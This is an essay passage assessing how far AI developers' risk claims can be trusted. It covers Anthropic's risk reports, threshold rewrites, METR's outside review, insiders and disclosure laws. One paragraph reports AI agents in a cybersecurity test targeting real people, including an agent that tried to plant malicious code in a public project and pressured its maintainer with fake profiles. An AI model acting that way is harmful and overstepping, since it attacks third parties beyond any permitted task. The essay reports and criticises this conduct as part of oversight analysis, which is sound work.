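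A stronger version of the charge is that Anthropic is proposing duties that would burden its rivals more. The duties resemble what it already does, including publishing a risk report at least every six months, so they would cost it less than a large rival that had published nothing similar. But a company that sincerely wanted these safeguards would also want its rivals to pay for them. The proposals are about equally consistent with self-interest and sincere concern, and knowing the motive would not establish how dangerous the models are.

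Developers also have reasons to play down risk, because doing so can help them release a model sooner, avoid liability or stay below a capability threshold. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company later discovered that its biological filters had not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had unfiltered access, and that in August the company raised its rating for February from "very low" to "low". The company's search of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse.

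The February rating appears to have been an honest mistake, since its authors had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Publishing the correction was embarrassing, which makes deliberate concealment less likely. But an honest mistake can falsely reassure the public as much as concealment can. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns that flawed assessments which rely on the difficulty of hands-on skills may create a false sense of security.

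### Changing the threshold

In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold applied to a model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now applies the threshold to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. With such a model, a well-resourced team could complete the whole process without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

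In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the first after the change, Anthropic called the change a "clarification" of what it had always meant and said that its arguments for why earlier models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. But in the policy's changelog, Anthropic wrote that the update "revises" the threshold. A critical review, *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, called the new threshold "strictly harder" to cross and the change a weakening of the policy. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also concluded that the new threshold was harder to cross.

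The critics are right on the most important point, because a model can greatly help a team without replacing its best specialist. But the new test is not harder in every respect. It covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the old one required far greater damage. It also compares the model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline is better than comparing each model only with its predecessor.

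The rewording may have affected whether Anthropic judged its models to meet the threshold. In February, Anthropic judged that its best model at the time could not yet give well-resourced attackers uplift in making new weapons. By August, according to The Next Web, it said its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. That uplift might have met the old threshold, depending on how destructive the weapons could be.

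Still, Anthropic does not seem to have changed the threshold simply to avoid adding safeguards. When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic's policy is mainly to extend its existing protections to more uses, and it had already blocked most biology on Fable 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) predicts that developers will rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and will act on an obvious danger that technically falls below one. He would rather they kept to the original rule even when it seems wrong, because a threshold is meant to settle the response in advance.

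Anthropic could answer much of this criticism by judging its next few models under both wordings and publishing the verdicts. This would show whether the change in wording had made a difference, and attackers would learn almost nothing from it.

An earlier revision was also convenient. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its stricter security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Later that month, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from many people getting round a model's filters, not from the few employees who might be able to steal it. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change well before it needed to meet the standard.

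In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. An Anthropic employee's personal account of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that the company could always revise them. The new policy relies on Anthropic making a strong argument that a model is safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic itself decides whether its argument is strong.

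### Where the analogy fails

Even in the Iraq case, the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau saw the evidence on the aluminium tubes and disputed the CIA's reading of it in writing. An AI developer has no rival department of this kind. Its own staff gather and analyse most of the evidence about a model that the company profits from.

Developers can sometimes see evidence that agencies cannot. Anthropic says that governments, UN panels and outside investigators have traditionally pieced together what they know about weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas a developer can find some of the work in its users' requests. In one case, Anthropic inferred that a rocket test in Yemen had failed, because the users returned to Claude within hours to find out why. That is unusually direct evidence, but Anthropic acknowledged that it could see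 little of the programme as a whole.

A developer can also act on its own warning by withholding a model or restricting what it does, whereas the United States could not shut down a Soviet laboratory. Readers can therefore compare a developer's words with its conduct. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A delay reduces sales, so it is better evidence of real concern than a statement alone. Anthropic's decision not to release its internal Model 2 is weaker evidence, because the company could still use the model for its own research and may have had other reasons for not releasing it.

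Outsiders can in principle repeat a test of an AI model, whereas nobody could retest the yellow rain samples after their destruction. In practice, outsiders can repeat only some of the tests. Ho and Berg found that the only biological evaluations whose results outsiders could clearly interpret were benchmarks, which are sets of questions that a computer can mark. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A researcher who asks a public model a dangerous question and gets a refusal has tested only the model's filter. Testing what a closed model knows requires a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

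The danger from an AI model also can't be searched for, as Iraq's trucks could be, because what the model might enable depends on who uses it, with what equipment and for how long. The decisive experiment would test whether novices with the model could make a real weapon, and no responsible researcher would run it. Even good trials must therefore use harmless substitutes, and people will disagree about how closely these resemble the real task.

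The absence of an attack doesn't prove much either. The model may be unable to help, the filters may have worked, or nobody capable may have tried. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model gives attackers serious help, and that the chance of a publicly known attack in the next year is 2% if it does and 0.5% if it does not. A year without an attack should lower the reader's estimate only to about 49.6%.

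Finally, findings about AI go out of date quickly. Meselson's team could still establish in the 1990s what had happened at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but a correct finding about one AI model may be of little use in assessing its successor a few months later. Tests also become outdated. According to Axios, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. Developers could reduce this problem by preserving old models so that researchers could compare them with new ones on better tests.

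### What happens to the historical cues

These differences change how much weight each cue from the older cases deserves.

| Cue | Weight for AI warnings | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The source had direct access | Less | Every developer has access to its own model |
| The warning is inconvenient | Less | A warning that costs sales can also advertise the model |
| The speaker admits uncertainty | Slightly less | Caveats can also protect a company from blame |
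| Later events failed to confirm the danger | Much less | Safeguards or a lack of attackers could explain it |
| The test had controls, and others repeated it | More | Outsiders can repeat some tests within weeks |
| Supporting sources are independent | More | Developers often use the same benchmarks and contractors |
| The wording changed without new evidence | More | A company can change the threshold as well as the claim |
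| The speaker allowed checks | More | A developer can allow many checks without exposing an informant |

If three companies report similar scores on the same virology benchmark, their agreement is good evidence that their models perform similarly on it, but not that the benchmark measures someone's ability to make a weapon. The results are not independent in that respect, because a flaw in the questions would affect all three.

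Refusing to allow checks should usually count more against a developer than against an intelligence agency. An agency may have to protect an informant's life, while a developer mostly has to protect dangerous details, which it can still show to a few vetted reviewers.

### Government institutes and outside reviewers

No inspectorate has the right to enter every AI company, so governments and developers have tried several substitutes. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes the AI safety institutes set up by Britain and the United States, which began developing biological tests for advanced models. These institutes can draw on government experts and secret information about real threats, which private reviewers may not have access to.

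Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has also shown that it will publish findings that embarrass a developer. On 4 August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test, according to a letter to the company from US Rep. Casar's office (2026). One agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake profiles to pressure the person in charge. The disclosure is good evidence of the institute's candour, but it concerned hacking. If an institute discovered a serious biological capability, it would have to keep much of its evidence secret, so the public would again have to trust a government.

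The most detailed example of an outside review of withheld evidence is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material and answered its questions. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to support it. METR instead relied largely on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use.

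Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Employees also read in the survey that it was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the key table was about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage reassuring answers. The US Army's yellow rain questionnaire had the opposite bias, since its first question was worded as if an attack had happened.

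Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But rechecking only the worrying answers tends to make the overall result more reassuring, even if everyone is honest.

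The review improved the public record. METR (2026) published its original criticisms in May along with a version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. But a non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic check the text first, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, but any review it had vetoed would be missing from the record. METR wants to limit this power to redactions in future.

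METR did not examine the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked the relevant expertise. Its agreement about automated research therefore does not support Anthropic's biological conclusions. The review also did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model Anthropic had announced by the time METR finished.

Anthropic's policy says outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company and should see almost everything. But it requires a full outside review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information readers need to judge the conclusion. Crossing a biological threshold would not trigger one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can also request a review. It had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web.

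### Insiders and disclosure laws

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out, as Mirzayanov did for the Soviet institute. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then released former employees from these agreements. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public about risks. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose money was good evidence that he was sincere, but the group mainly complained about secrecy and weak oversight rather than a specific biological finding.

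Anthropic's policy forbids retaliation against staff who report possible breaches, and says that no agreement will stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. In February 2026 the company also gave staff a way to ask informally about possible violations (Anthropic, 2026). These rules make it easier for staff to speak up, but an employee who has seen a dangerous biological result may still have good reason not to publish it. That employee needs someone outside the company who can receive the information safely and act on it.

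Anthropic has also had its own model, Claude Mythos 5, check part of the August risk report for omissions, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model's review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that an incident had been removed entirely from the public version. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these criticisms, but a 24-minute review by a model the company trained is no substitute for an independent reviewer.

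Laws can require disclosure that companies might otherwise avoid. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bans materially misleading statements about these risks and protects some employees who report them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, mainly to officials.

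These laws make silence and false reassurance riskier for a company, but they do not make all the evidence public. California allows redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and exempts incident reports from its public records law. A company can therefore comply fully and still leave outsiders without the details they need to judge its biological tests.

Anthropic's proposed federal law would go further and require an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models. It also says that a reader of the public report should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything. That would be an excellent standard for any warning based on secret evidence. Anthropic's February report did not meet this standard on automated research, since METR said it would probably have disagreed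 with the conclusion if it had only had the report's evidence to rely on.

Elected representatives can also question AI developers, but a letter, unlike a subpoena, cannot compel a reply. On 24 August, Anthropic answered Rep. Casar's letter about its security incidents. In a second letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) listed questions that it said the company had not fully answered, including which models and period its review of 141,006 test runs covered and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. Answering those two questions would hardly have helped an attacker.
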